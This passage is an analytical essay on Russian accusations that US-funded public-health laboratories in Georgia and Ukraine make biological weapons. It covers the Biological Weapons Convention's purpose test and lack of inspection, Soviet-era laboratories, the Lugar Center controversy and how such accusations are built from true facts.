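# Judging and Answering Weapons Accusations against Foreign-Funded Defensive Laboratories

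## What the biological weapons ban permits, and why the United States paid for laboratories abroad

For well over a decade, Russian officials and media have accused the United States of developing biological weapons in laboratories that it pays for in other former Soviet republics. Their main targets are the Richard G. Lugar Center for Public Health Research, outside Tbilisi in Georgia, and a group of public-health and veterinary laboratories in Ukraine. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia expanded the accusation and pursued it through the complaint procedures of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. In November 2022 the UN Security Council rejected a Russian draft resolution calling for an inquiry (Zanders, 2023, *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*). The United States, Ukraine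 and Georgia reject the accusation, but they do not deny that the laboratories exist, that the Pentagon paid for much of what is in them, or that their staff handle dangerous germs. The dispute is over the purpose of the work, which also determines whether it is lawful under the treaty.

### The rule of purpose

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It bans the possession of biological weapons, whereas the 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only their use. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 185 member states and quotes the treaty's central promise. Under Article I, members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic (disease-preventing),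 protective or other peaceful purposes. They make the same promise about any weapon, device or delivery system built to spread these agents in war or with other hostile intent.

Under Article I, whether an agent is lawful depends on its purpose, type and quantity, not on a list of forbidden germs. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. For example, the bacterium that causes anthrax still kills livestock in parts of Ukraine and the Caucasus. A veterinary laboratory may lawfully keep a few frozen vials of a strain from a local outbreak, both to compare with samples from new cases and confirm the disease, and to check that a vaccine or test kit still works. But if someone grows the same strain by the hundred litres, dries the spores and mills them into particles small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, the stock breaches Article I, because no diagnostic laboratory needs that much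 of it or needs it in that form.

Some cases are harder to judge. A vaccine factory grows bacteria in large vats, and a defence laboratory may need some spores in a form that floats to test a mask or an air detector. Protection is a permitted purpose, but the treaty sets no quantity limit for any agent, and its members have never agreed on one. The treaty also does not list research among the forbidden acts. Defensive research, meaning work on dangerous agents to detect, prevent or treat the harm they cause, is therefore legal even where it uses the strains and some of the techniques that an attacker would use.

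The drafters had good reason to write the rule this way, because a fixed list would have gone out of date and outlawed hospital laboratories. But an outsider who sees only a freezer inventory, a high-containment room or a funding contract cannot tell whether a state is keeping the rule. The outsider also has to look at the amounts and form of the material, any equipment with no civilian use, and who directs the work and receives the results.

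### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has no inspectorate, unlike the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons, whose members created an organisation in The Hague to check declared sites. Zanders traces part of this gap to the drafting. The negotiators modelled Article V, under which members undertake to consult one another about problems, on a clause in the 1971 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed, but they left out its verification provisions. Article VI allows a member to ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, but five states hold a veto there.

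Member states tried to repair this. In 1995 a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group began work in Geneva on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading an insect pest over Cuban crops, and the members could not reach a finding. The British chair of the proceedings wrote to all of them that the experience underlined how much they needed an effective protocol. By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had proposed a compromise text. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and a permanent organisation would have investigated suspicions on request.

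The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and said that redrafting could not fix it. The American delegation argued that declarations and visits would not catch a cheat, because a weapons programme could too easily be hidden within ordinary biological work, and that foreign visitors might learn secrets of American biodefence and the drug industry. In December, at the treaty's fifth review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year without a final declaration, and the group never resumed negotiations. It is hard to know whether inspectors would have quieted the later Russian charges, because an accuser can dispute an inspector's report as easily as a ministry's. Inspectors would at least have given other countries a finding that came from neither side.

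Members instead rely on a system of confidence-building measures. Since 1986 they have been politically committed, though not legally bound, to file a yearly declaration covering matters including high-containment laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. Zanders reports that 99 of the 184 member states filed in 2022, after a decade of steady growth. No common body analyses the declarations, and each stays confidential unless the state that filed it agrees to publication. A state with a long run of consistent, published declarations can cite them when it is accused, but they are still only its own account.

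Article X commits members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of biology, and gives each of them a right to take part. The treaty therefore encourages members to help other countries build disease laboratories. The United States reported its laboratory assistance to the other members under Article X, including in a working paper of November 2021, three months before the invasion. An accuser can present a contract for such assistance as proof of a breach of Article I simply by attributing a different purpose to it.

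### What the Soviet Union left behind

The United States funded these laboratories because the Soviet Union, a party to the BWC, had violated it on a vast scale. The Soviet Union had made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. When it dissolved in 1991, it had dozens of biological weapons facilities with tens of thousands of employees, according to the US Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* (June 2022).

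Beside its weapons institutes, the Soviet Union had an older network, the anti-plague system. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Plagued by Errors*, traces it to 11 laboratories that the tsarist government founded in the 1890s to deal with outbreaks of plague. By the late 1970s it had 87 facilities and 14,000 staff, who monitored anthrax, brucellosis, tularemia and other diseases that pass from animals to people, and made vaccines. In the 1960s the system led a programme of defence against biological attack, codenamed Project 5. According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (2008), by the mid-1970s it also had tasks in the offensive programme, codenamed Ferment.

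The stations' contributions show how hard it is to judge a laboratory's purpose. At a few large institutes, such as those in Saratov, Rostov and Volgograd, staff took an active part in both defensive and offensive work. Elsewhere, small teams ran secret projects whose aim only the team leader knew. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that scientists probably most often contributed without knowing it. They studied local disease and reported their findings to a central database, which institutes under military officers reviewed for the weapons programme. A visitor to such a station would have seen ordinary disease surveillance, and the scientists would have described it that way in good faith. This history gives some reason to ask where any laboratory's data go and who reads them.

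Melikishvili notes that few anti-plague facilities outside Russia took a direct part in the weapons programme. They did, however, have large collections of dangerous strains, some of them highly virulent and resistant to antibiotics, and people who knew how to handle them.

After 1991 the network broke up into national pieces across 11 countries. On average the facilities lost about half their budgets and 40 per cent of their staff, and by 2004 a senior scientist with 25 years' experience might earn between $20 and $100 a month. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes strains kept in labelled vials in kitchen refrigerators with simple locks or wax seals, and paper logs on open bookshelves. Thieves took the barbed wire from the fences to sell as scrap. She found no indication that terrorist groups in the region had shown interest in biological weapons, and most of the known intruders were drunk or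 looking for metal, but the poor security was still an obvious danger.

### Where the money came from

The money for repairs came from the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme (CTR), which Congress created in 1991 and which is often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. CTR pays to secure or convert weapons sites, materials and expertise, at first only in the former Soviet Union. It began with nuclear weapons and later added chemical and biological ones. From the late 1990s the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon body, handled the funds. Pentagon funding of civilian disease laboratories can look strange to outsiders, but it followed from Washington's decision to class poorly guarded germs as a weapons problem. *DoD Continues Efforts To Reduce WMD Proliferation Threat* (2004) reports that Lisa Bronson, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate panel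 that year that American security gained from keeping Russia's "bio-weapons technology, pathogen collections and expertise out of terrorist hands".

The programme began its biological work at anti-plague sites with physical security. At the institute in Almaty, Kazakhstan, it put up a high fence and installed armed guards, motion detectors and reinforced doors, with similar work to follow in Tashkent and Tbilisi. It also paid for five research projects that employed 52 people, so that they would not need to sell their skills elsewhere. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this approach was too narrow. She argued that collecting dangerous strains at a few guarded sites made sense for a former weapons plant, but that an anti-plague station exists to go out and isolate fresh strains, and such work had already fallen by 60 per cent since 1992 for lack of money and staff. She advised funding public health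 as well as security. Programmes in Georgia and Ukraine later included a good deal of disease surveillance, which made the laboratories more useful to their countries and also gave them more samples and data to explain.

Ukraine joined the threat reduction program through an agreement that its health ministry and the Pentagon signed on 29 August 2005, during a visit to Kyiv by Lugar and a junior senator, Barack Obama. Arms Control Today's *Threat Reduction Program Extends Reach to Ukrainian Biological Facilities* reported that the agreement would fund safer storage of pathogens, better detection and diagnosis of outbreaks, including the means to tell a natural one from an attack, and peaceful employment for scientists with dangerous knowledge. The agreement also provided for Ukraine to share pathogens with American laboratories, a provision that later drew suspicion. The intended recipients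 of aid included old anti-plague facilities, which Lugar's spokesman said "were threats and they are threats". Chaney (2023), in *DTRA and Ministry of Health of Ukraine Strengthen Commitment to Transparency*, reported that DTRA and the ministry signed a renewed agreement in November 2023.

### The laboratories and their owners

In Georgia the programme built a new laboratory outside Tbilisi. DTRA broke ground in August 2004, and the building opened in March 2011 as the Central Public Health Reference Laboratory, later called the Lugar Center. *The Birth of a Laboratory* (Soares 2012), an account for the US Army's medical service, gives its area as 8,000 square metres, of which about 2,550 are laboratories at biosafety levels 2 and 3. Level 3, the second highest of four, is for germs that can cause grave illness when inhaled. The plan was for one centre to serve both human and animal health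 by confirming diagnoses, storing the region's pathogens and training staff. The US Army expected to be a tenant, with a small research unit studying wound infections, insect-borne disease and gut infections.

The Army had run such units with Thailand and Kenya for decades, and its officers were open about their motives. They wanted medical products that protect both soldiers and the public, and one general spoke of friendship in "a part of the world where we still need to have some friends". Another officer insisted that the Army does not run other governments' laboratories.

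American officials still say that the Lugar Center belongs to Georgia. The building cost the United States $150 million, and the Georgian government owns and operates it, according to the US Army Medical Research Directorate-Georgia's *Lugar Center supports Georgian NCDC on COVID-19 response* (2020). The directorate is a US Army unit housed there alongside Georgia's national disease control centre. According to Грузия Online's *И.о. посла США Эми Диас посетила Центр Лугара* (2026), the US embassy said after the acting ambassador's visit in August 2026 that the centre was one of 20 laboratories the United States had fully handed over to Georgia in 2015, and that the health ministry runs it. The ambassador also met staff of the Army's research institute, and the embassy said that disease monitoring there informs the US government and its partners, including Georgia's armed forces. It is therefore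 true but incomplete to say that Georgia owns the centre, and whoever speaks for it would do better to mention the Army unit first.

Ukraine has no single equivalent of the $150 million building in Georgia. *The Department of Defense's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, a US Department of Defense fact sheet of 11 March 2022, puts American spending there since 2005 at about $200 million across 46 sites, which include health facilities and diagnostic sites as well as laboratories. That is a little over $4 million a site on average. The sites belong to the Ukrainian government, which runs them through its health and agricultural authorities. They diagnose disease in people and animals, and the Pentagon credits them with work on COVID-19 and on African swine fever, a lethal disease of pigs. Keeping live pathogens is part of this work because laboratories need them to confirm outbreaks, which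 World Health Organization rules require every member state to be able to detect.

The programme does have one link to the Ukrainian military. DTRA's *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* lists three mobile diagnostic laboratories that the programme gave to the defence ministry for use in disease emergencies. DTRA also describes its work in Ukraine as the conversion of "former Soviet biological weapons (BW) research facilities", a phrase that is hard to reconcile with Melikishvili's remark about stations outside Russia and that an accuser could quote. The figures and descriptions all come from the accused government and call for the same caution as any party's account of itself. The 2005 agreement, however, has long been public in the State Department's treaty series.

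### Russia as recipient and partner

Russia itself took part in this programme. The US Department of Defense says that CTR and related work destroyed 2,531 missiles and moved more than 600 shipments of nuclear warheads to safer storage or destruction, nearly all of it in Russia. In 1994 Russia, the United States, the European Union and Japan founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre in Kyiv served Ukraine, Georgia and several neighbours. The department also says that thousands of former Russian biological weapons scientists took part in public-health projects with their government's full approval. Until 2014, Russian representatives on the Moscow centre's board also approved similar projects in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Armenia, and often joined in them. American specialists worked in Russian-owned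 laboratories until that year.

President Dmitry Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would leave the centre, which opened its new office in Astana, Kazakhstan, in June 2014. Russia's earlier consent makes it hard to argue that American money for a former Soviet disease laboratory is suspicious in itself, since for two decades Moscow accepted such money at home and voted for such projects in neighbouring countries. That consent does not show that every later contract was legitimate, because the board in Moscow voted on the centre's projects and had no say over what DTRA built near Tbilisi or bought for Ukraine.

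## How an accusation is built from true facts, as at the Lugar Center

The accusers of the laboratory near Tbilisi rarely had to invent the basic facts, because Georgia and the United States had announced most of them. They added other documents, many of them genuine, and asserted a connection. Leitenberg's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* gives the fullest dated record of how they did it. Leitenberg, an American scholar of biological weapons, considers the charges deliberate lies. His record of who made which claim, and when, is more useful to a sceptical reader than his verdicts.

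### What makes a lawful laboratory easy to accuse

A laboratory that confirms outbreaks has to keep dangerous germs. The Lugar Center is Georgia's only store for what officials call especially dangerous pathogens, according to VOA's *Is a Secret US Lab in Georgia Spreading Deadly Pathogens*, a fact-check by the US government's broadcaster. Before the centre opened, the old anti-plague station and several other institutes each held some of them. Moving them into one biosafety level 3 building reduced the risk of theft and accident, but it also let an accuser point to one building that held all of Georgia's stored plague and anthrax. Most of the collection dates from Soviet times, according to Leitenberg's account of a visit by the Media Development Foundation, a small Georgian organisation.

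The fences and guards that protect such a collection of germs from thieves look sinister too. 24h's *Mạng lưới vũ khí sinh học bí mật của Mỹ*, a Vietnamese article that draws on the Russian state broadcaster RT, opens with the centre's double fence and armed patrols and then asks what the site hides.

The money came from DTRA, the Pentagon's threat reduction agency, which is the fact accusers cite most often. Gennady Onishchenko, Russia's chief sanitary inspector until October 2013 and then an aide to the prime minister, remarked in 2016 that the Pentagon had not built the lab to protect Georgian children from measles. The remark is persuasive because it is partly right, since the US Army did want to protect its own soldiers. The BWC permits that, but few newspaper readers know it.

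Foreign staff and contractors give accusers specific people and companies to name. Besides the US Army's research unit, accusers could point to the American engineering company Bechtel, a contractor on the Georgian laboratories. A 2011 article had tied Bechtel to chemicals sold to Iraq in the 1980s. When two Filipino workers at the centre died, a writer asked on a website how their deaths were linked to the flies that spread leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. The same writer later wrote that gas poisoning in their flat was suspected.

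Accusers also quote the clauses on samples and secrecy in Ukraine's 2005 agreement with the Pentagon. The Ukrainian health ministry agreed to send the Pentagon, on request, samples of dangerous pathogens collected in Ukraine for joint research with a peaceful or protective aim. The ministry must also withhold from the public any information the Pentagon marks as sensitive. Russian officials read the two clauses together as a way to send local strains to the American military and hide the results. The American reading is that outside laboratories need fresh strains to check a diagnosis or a vaccine, and that security details for a plague collection should not be published.

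The wording deserves some criticism, since the Pentagon decides what counts as sensitive and the text does not limit the label to security matters. A narrower clause that listed what may stay secret would have given an accuser less to quote. Still, permission to withhold information is not evidence that anyone withheld a weapons project, and the sample clause repeats the limits in Article I of the BWC.

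Human samples caused a separate alarm in 2017. The US Air Force had advertised for tissue and genetic samples from people in Russia, and in October President Vladimir Putin asked publicly why foreigners were collecting such material from different ethnic groups. An Air Force spokesman said the research concerned injuries to muscles and bones. Leitenberg, who does not support the Russian claim, found it unclear why the Air Force could not have sought the samples in Colorado. A senior Russian medical scientist, Mikhail Davydov, told the Moscow Times that samples had moved in both directions for 20 years.

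The accusation also draws on the centre's location in Tbilisi. The Russian border is roughly 100 kilometres away, and South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia under Russian protection, is closer. Laboratories meant to secure what the Soviet Union left behind were bound to be near Russia. In 2016 Onishchenko suggested that the centre might be behind the appearance in Abkhazia, another breakaway region, of mosquitoes able to carry the Zika virus. He put the laboratory about 100 kilometres from the mosquitoes, but the Abkhaz coast is more than 250 kilometres from Tbilisi.

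Finally, no laboratory can prove that nothing else happens inside it. A visitor sees only the rooms that are open on the day, and an accuser can always ask about another room or another day. In 2016 Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, argued that the American refusal to accept joint verification of biological research gave grounds for suspicion, according to VOA. The general complaint has some force, because the United States did reject the inspection protocol in 2001, but it has less force for this laboratory. In July 2013 the head of Georgia's disease control centre, Amiran Gamkrelidze, invited Onishchenko to send people from his agency, and according to Leitenberg nobody replied or came. Onishchenko said within days that Georgian explanations had only deepened Russian anxiety. According to Anjaparidze (2020), in *Russia Dusts Off Conspiracy Theories about Georgia’s Lugar Center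 Laboratory*, Georgia later reportedly refused a Russian request for unlimited access to every unit of the laboratory. Most governments would refuse that to a neighbour whose troops are stationed in their territory, but a refusal looks like an admission to people who already suspect the laboratory.

### From rumour to official charge, 2007 to 2017

In May 2007, while the Lugar Center was under construction near Tbilisi, the head of Russia's security service, Nikolai Patrushev, reportedly told Putin that Western medical centres, including the Harvard School of Public Health, were helping to develop genetic weapons against Russians. That November a journalist asked Vladimir Filippov, the commander of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, whether any state was developing biological weapons. Filippov answered that no official evidence of this was available. Eleven years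 later, his successor made the most serious of the charges against Georgia.

Russia and Georgia fought a war in August 2008. Leitenberg dates the campaign against the Georgian laboratories from a December 2009 article in Pravda, which claimed that someone was secretly developing biological weapons in Georgia and that the Americans were trying to deliver them to Iran. On 27 March 2011, nine days after the centre opened, a Georgian writer named Joni Simonishvili published a longer article. He wrote that local people believed the building was a weapons laboratory, placed near the airport so that the weapons could be deployed quickly. Much of his article accurately described what the Soviet anti-plague stations in Georgia had done for the Soviet weapons programme. He also quoted Senator Lugar as calling the site a store for biological weapons, which Leitenberg thinks was a garbled reference to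 its Soviet past. The quotation kept changing as others repeated it, and by August 2013 a Russian television film claimed that Lugar had described Bechtel as a manufacturer of biological weapons.

Officials joined in from 2012, so Anjaparidze counts the attacks from that year. That April, Onishchenko blamed Georgia for bringing African swine fever into southern Russia and called it "economic subversion". The disease did spread from Georgia, where it broke out in 2007, but the centre did not open until 2011, and the virus was of a type known from south-eastern Africa. Valery Glazko, a member of the Russian Academy of Agricultural Sciences, told a Russian publication the next year that Russian complacency was a more likely cause of the outbreaks and that he found Onishchenko's arguments surprising.

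The charge became state policy in the summer of 2013. The agreement under which the United States had paid for threat reduction work in Russia expired that June. On 19 July the Russian foreign ministry responded to an annual report in which the United States had again questioned Russia's compliance with the BWC. In its response, the ministry also complained about Pentagon biological work near Russia's borders. The next day Onishchenko called the Lugar Center a US Navy laboratory outside Georgian control and a direct violation of the treaty. He made five more such statements between 10 September and 17 October. No Navy unit ran the centre, and Georgia was then bringing it under its own health ministry.

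The most developed example is a 49-page article published in January 2018 under the name of Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, a Bulgarian journalist. It appeared on South Front, a website that the US government links to Russian intelligence. The article reproduced dozens of real documents, including contracts for the Lugar Center and American reports from the offensive weapons programme that President Nixon ended in 1969. It followed old reports on anthrax or tularemia with references to the same germ in Georgia, so that readers inferred a continuous programme. The inference fails because a public-health laboratory in a country with anthrax has to study anthrax. Leitenberg states as fact that Russian intelligence services compiled the article, but elsewhere he calls this only the most likely assumption, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

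### Giorgadze's papers and Kirillov's briefing

Igor Giorgadze, a KGB officer in Soviet times, was Georgia's minister of state security from 1993 to 1995. He fled to Moscow after an attempt to kill President Eduard Shevardnadze, in which he was accused of taking part. In September 2018 he released two bundles of papers that he said came from friends in Georgia. One contained Georgian records of patients who had died after treatment for hepatitis C, and the other contained American patents for devices that could spread germs or infected mosquitoes. He conceded that the papers might be very elaborate fakes. RT publicised them on 16 September but noted that it could not verify them.

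Nine days later Vladimir Yermakov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, drew on the material at a press conference and accused the Pentagon of using Georgians as guinea pigs. On 4 October Major General Igor Kirillov, Filippov's successor as head of the biological defence troops, gave a briefing at the defence ministry. DW's *Russia claims US tested bioweapons in Georgia* (2018) quotes him as saying that the near-simultaneous deaths of many volunteers implied that the centre had tested a highly toxic chemical or lethal biological agent under the guise of treatment.

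According to *Russia claims US running secret biological weapons lab in Georgia* (2018), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, Kirillov also pointed to the spread of swine fever and to ticks carrying Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in southern Russia. He asked why the Lugar Center was storing patents for a drone that releases infected insects and for projectiles that carry germs.

The patents were real, but Leitenberg traced them to a single private inventor in Virginia and found no connection with the centre or with any US weapons programme. Patents are public, so anyone can download one and put it in a folder with other papers. An inventor need not show that a device works, and inventors commonly list every imaginable use in order to claim it. In his question, Kirillov assumed that the papers had come from the laboratory's files, which is what he needed to show.

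The story looked better supported than it was because many outlets repeated it. Myth Detector, a US government-funded project of the Media Development Foundation, found 14 outlets recycling one another's versions between 5 and 25 September 2018. Most of these versions originated with Gaytandzhieva or Jeffrey Silverman, an American living in Tbilisi who had appeared in the Russian film of 2013. The day after Giorgadze's release, Gaytandzhieva published hacked emails between Georgian and American health officials. The emails concerned the American military scientists at the centre, whose presence was no secret, but she presented them as proof of trafficking in blood and pathogens.

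### The deaths and the hepatitis C programme

The death tolls in different accounts cover different sets of deaths. Kirillov's 73 is made up of 24 patients who he said died in December 2015 and another 49 as the supposed trials went on. Giorgadze's own figure, reported by the news site EaDaily and repeated by Anjaparidze, is 191 deaths in 2015 and 2016. Leitenberg counts 30 in the Georgian records that Giorgadze released. None of these is a count of people whom a doctor or court found to have died from an experiment.

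Georgia began a national programme in April 2015 to eliminate hepatitis C, a virus that destroys the liver over decades. The main drug was sofosbuvir, which the American company Gilead sells as Sovaldi and which Germany, France and the United States also use. Leitenberg cites figures from Myth Detector showing that doctors had treated 36,012 patients at 32 institutions, with a cure rate of 98 per cent. The same source gives 24,481 people cured between April 2015 and October 2017, which is 68 per cent of those treated, so the 98 per cent rate presumably covers patients who had finished the course and taken the final test.

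The deaths are few for a programme of that size. Kirillov's 73 deaths would be about 0.2 per cent of patients. Giorgadze's 191 would be about 0.5 per cent, or roughly 1 per cent if only half of the patients had started treatment by the end of 2016. Some deaths were certain because the programme at first gave priority to people with severe liver disease, many of whom were close to death when they joined. The drug can clear the virus, but often too late to save a liver that is already failing.

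The 24 deaths in one month are the only part of the claim that would merit a closer look. A fair test would compare them with the deaths expected among people of the same age with equally damaged livers, but Giorgadze's papers did not include the patients' state of health. Kirillov argued instead that because Sovaldi had caused no deaths in Russia, the Georgian patients must have received something else. But he was comparing deaths caused by the drug in Russia with deaths from any cause in Georgia. He also described the dead as volunteers while saying that the trials took place against their will.

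To prove the charge, an accuser would have to show that more patients died than their illness explains, that they received some other substance, and that the Lugar Center supplied it. Giorgadze's papers bear only on the first point and do not settle it. A BBC investigation published in November 2018 found no truth in the claims. Experts from 17 countries who visited the centre that month reported no sign of weapons work.

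The programme still suffered. Silverman had been telling Georgians since January 2018 that their hepatitis medicine was an illegal vaccine. The medicine was legal and was not a vaccine, but the claim could frighten patients away from a cure.

### COVID-19, and the centre today

The accusers reused the story in 2020 without new evidence. On 17 April Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, blamed Pentagon-controlled laboratories in former Soviet republics for the severity of Russia's COVID-19 outbreak, and alluded to Georgia. Eleven days later the authorities in South Ossetia accused Georgian and American agencies of deliberately infecting residents there. Anjaparidze notes that some Chinese media repeated the Russian accusations, although Georgian and Chinese officials in Tbilisi issued a joint statement on 2 May defending the centre, which was then running the country's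 most trusted COVID-19 tests.

In July 2022 Zakharova added the claim that the centre studied insects as carriers of dangerous agents. JAMnews' *Russian propaganda on biological weapons in Georgia* reports that Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist close to the Kremlin, alleged experiments on psychiatric patients in Georgia and Ukraine. In 2026 the pro-Russian site PolitNavigator claimed that the United States had secretly moved laboratory equipment, pathogens and specialists from Ukraine to Georgia, Armenia and Kazakhstan. Its main witness for Georgia was again Silverman. Another speaker correctly cited the cost of the building and the presence of the Army unit, then asked whether the purpose was to make and spread biological weapons.

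The Georgian government still maintains that the centre is a public-health laboratory under its own health ministry, although its relations with Washington have broken down. On 31 July 2024 the United States suspended more than $95 million in aid, citing the government's anti-democratic actions. The health minister, Mikheil Sarjveladze, said that the centre and the disease control agency would lose at most about 2 million lari (around $740,000), which paid for research and training, as Sakartvelos Ambebi's *US suspends funding for Lugar Laboratory and NCDC projects* reported. He later said, according to Interpressnews' *Mikheil Sarjveladze*, that the centre had kept working without interruption and that he hoped joint projects would return to normal.

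The size of the earlier American contribution is less clear. In JAMnews' *Talk of stopping projects*, Gamkrelidze, by then the former director, put it at $10 million a year for science and training. He also said that grants and projects from the United States, the European Union and the United Nations totaled about 10 million lari, or $3.7 million, in August 2022. These figures are inconsistent, and someone may have confused the currencies. He and Leitenberg agree that the Georgian state has paid for the upkeep since 2018. American officials remain in contact with the center. The acting ambassador also met staff from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when she visited in August 2026, according to 1TV's *US Embassy Chargé d’Affaires visits Lugar Center* (2026). The embassy gave no figure for current American spending.

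The quarrel between the Georgian and American governments is evidence against the accusation. Georgia's ruling party has been in office since 2012, and its ministry has the centre's keys, freezers and staff records. The party has accused Western powers of meddling in Georgian politics, and it would gain favour in Moscow if it exposed a secret American weapons project. Instead, it has defended the centre and expressed regret over the lost grants. A sceptic can answer that ministers would be exposing their own complicity, but they have had much less reason to protect Washington since 2024.

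### Criticism from outside Moscow

The most serious grounds for distrust come from American conduct before the centre existed. On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret biodefence projects in the New York Times. In Clear Vision, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, using harmless substitutes for the germs. In Bacchus, DTRA had bought commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory grew only a harmless bacterium. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997, and to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

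Each project had a defensive rationale, but Clear Vision is hard to reconcile with the treaty. Article I's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins, but not weapons and delivery devices designed for hostile use, which the article bans separately. A defender can argue that a copy built for study is not designed for hostile use, and American officials had disagreed among themselves on this point. Officials also told the newspaper that wanting to keep such work secret was a significant reason the United States rejected the inspection protocol that summer.

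This record supports some of what Russia alleges. The United States conducted secret work close to the treaty's limits and resisted inspection partly for that reason, and one of the agencies involved also paid for the Lugar Center. Anyone who trusted American assurances before September 2001 had reason to trust them less afterwards. But none of this is evidence about the laboratory in Tbilisi. The United States ran the three projects on its own soil, where secrecy is easiest to keep. A building that belongs to another government and hosts scientists from several countries, and occasionally Russian television crews, would be a poor choice for a fourth. The American statute against biological weapons covers offences by US nationals anywhere in the world, so moving the work to Georgia would not have made it legal, although some accusers say Washington moved it abroad to escape its own laws.

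Pentagon funding is a fair objection, but a weaker one than it sounds. It put a military agency's name on contracts for veterinary tests, and planners in Washington could have foreseen the suspicion this would cause. If the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had paid for the same freezers, the accusers would have lost their most persuasive point, but the freezers would have held the same vials. The source of the money therefore helps explain why people believe the charge, but it is not evidence of what the staff do.

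Poor public explanations have done more harm. American and Georgian sources date the transfer of the centre to Georgia variously to 2013, 2015 and 2018, probably because they count different steps, such as management, legal ownership of the whole network and upkeep. To a suspicious reader, the conflicting dates look like a badly prepared cover story. In July 2013 two Russian news organisations quoted Gamkrelidze as saying that Russian experts had already inspected the laboratory. Georgian officials told Leitenberg in 2020 that Gamkrelidze had never said so and that no such inspection took place. After Kirillov's briefing a Pentagon spokesman, Eric Pahon, denied the charge, said that these were "not US facilities", and turned to Russia's conduct in Syria and Crimea. He was right about the ownership, but he did not discuss the hepatitis figures or the patents. Leitenberg calls this a typical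 lost opportunity. Poor answers like these fail to refute a false charge, but they are not evidence that it is true.

### Why Moscow might want the charge

Scholars and officials have proposed several motives for the campaign, some better supported than others. The best supported is pressure on Georgia through trade. In October 2013 Onishchenko, whose agency decided which foods were safe to import, said openly that Russia still linked the admission of Georgian products to its market with American military activity in Georgia. Nurlan Aliyev, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found a wider pattern in which Russia cited biological threats when it imposed economic sanctions on its neighbours. Trade cannot explain the whole campaign, which went on long after Georgian wine had returned to Russian shops.

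A second proposed aim is to push American military scientists out of the region, or at least to get Russian ones in. A 2019 agreement with Armenia gave Russia access to a similar US-built laboratory there, and Anjaparidze presumes that Russia wants the same in Georgia. The request for unlimited access fits this aim well. Gamkrelidze suggests that Russia also resents Georgia no longer depending on it for high-level laboratory work, but he offers no evidence beyond his own experience.

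Many Western commentators saw the briefing of October 2018 as a diversion. That same day, British, Dutch and American officials had accused Russian military intelligence of cyberattacks, including an attempt to hack the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, which was investigating the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England that March. In April a Russian member of parliament, Frants Klintsevich, had suggested that the nerve agent used on Skripal might have come from Georgia or Ukraine, a clear attempt at diversion. The timing may explain why the defence ministry spoke on that day, but it does not explain a campaign that was then almost nine years old. Leitenberg prefers to read the accusations as what they appear to be, an effort to persuade people that the United States violates the BWC.

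Parachini (2022) suggested that Russia might use the charges to block agreement on stronger measures under the BWC. *Diplomacy disrupted*, a study of the treaty's review conference late that year, found that discussion of the Russian allegations took more than three hours and contributed to a stunted final document. This is evidence that the allegations affected the conference, but it is harder to say whether Moscow intended that.

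Some Russian officials may also believe part of what they say. When Putin raised the tissue samples in 2017, a Russian academician said that someone had badly deceived him. Leitenberg thinks it far more probable that Putin knew the story was false, given his career in the KGB and his staff's part in the campaign, but concedes that outsiders can never settle the question. Patrushev reportedly gave his 2007 warning to the president rather than to the public, which counts against the view that everyone at the top was lying. Soviet officers had also used disease laboratories as cover for weapons work, and men who served in that system may naturally suspect others of doing the same.

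## Testing the evidence against the Ukrainian laboratories, claim by claim

Russia has supplied more documents for its case against the Ukrainian laboratories than for its case against the Lugar Center. According to Zanders, the dossier that Russian officials circulated in 2022 is more than 300 pages long. They presented the core of it to other BWC members at a closed meeting in Geneva that September. Russia concentrated there on an American patent, the germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone and the Pentagon's money, according to Lentzos in *Biological weapon allegations*. The United States and Ukraine answered in technical presentations. State Department spokesman Price (2022) said in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* that these had "strongly refuted" the charge. British government experts also examined the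 documents. The British ambassador, Liddle (2022), published the main points of their analysis in *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*, which is specific enough to compare with what Russia wrote.

Each claim in such a dossier needs the same checks: what the document records, apart from the accuser's summary of it; whether it is authentic and was already public; what lawful work would have produced it; and what a weapons programme would have left behind that lawful work would not. The last check decides most cases, because a vial of anthrax looks the same in a lawful laboratory and a weapons laboratory.

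### Captured papers and public papers

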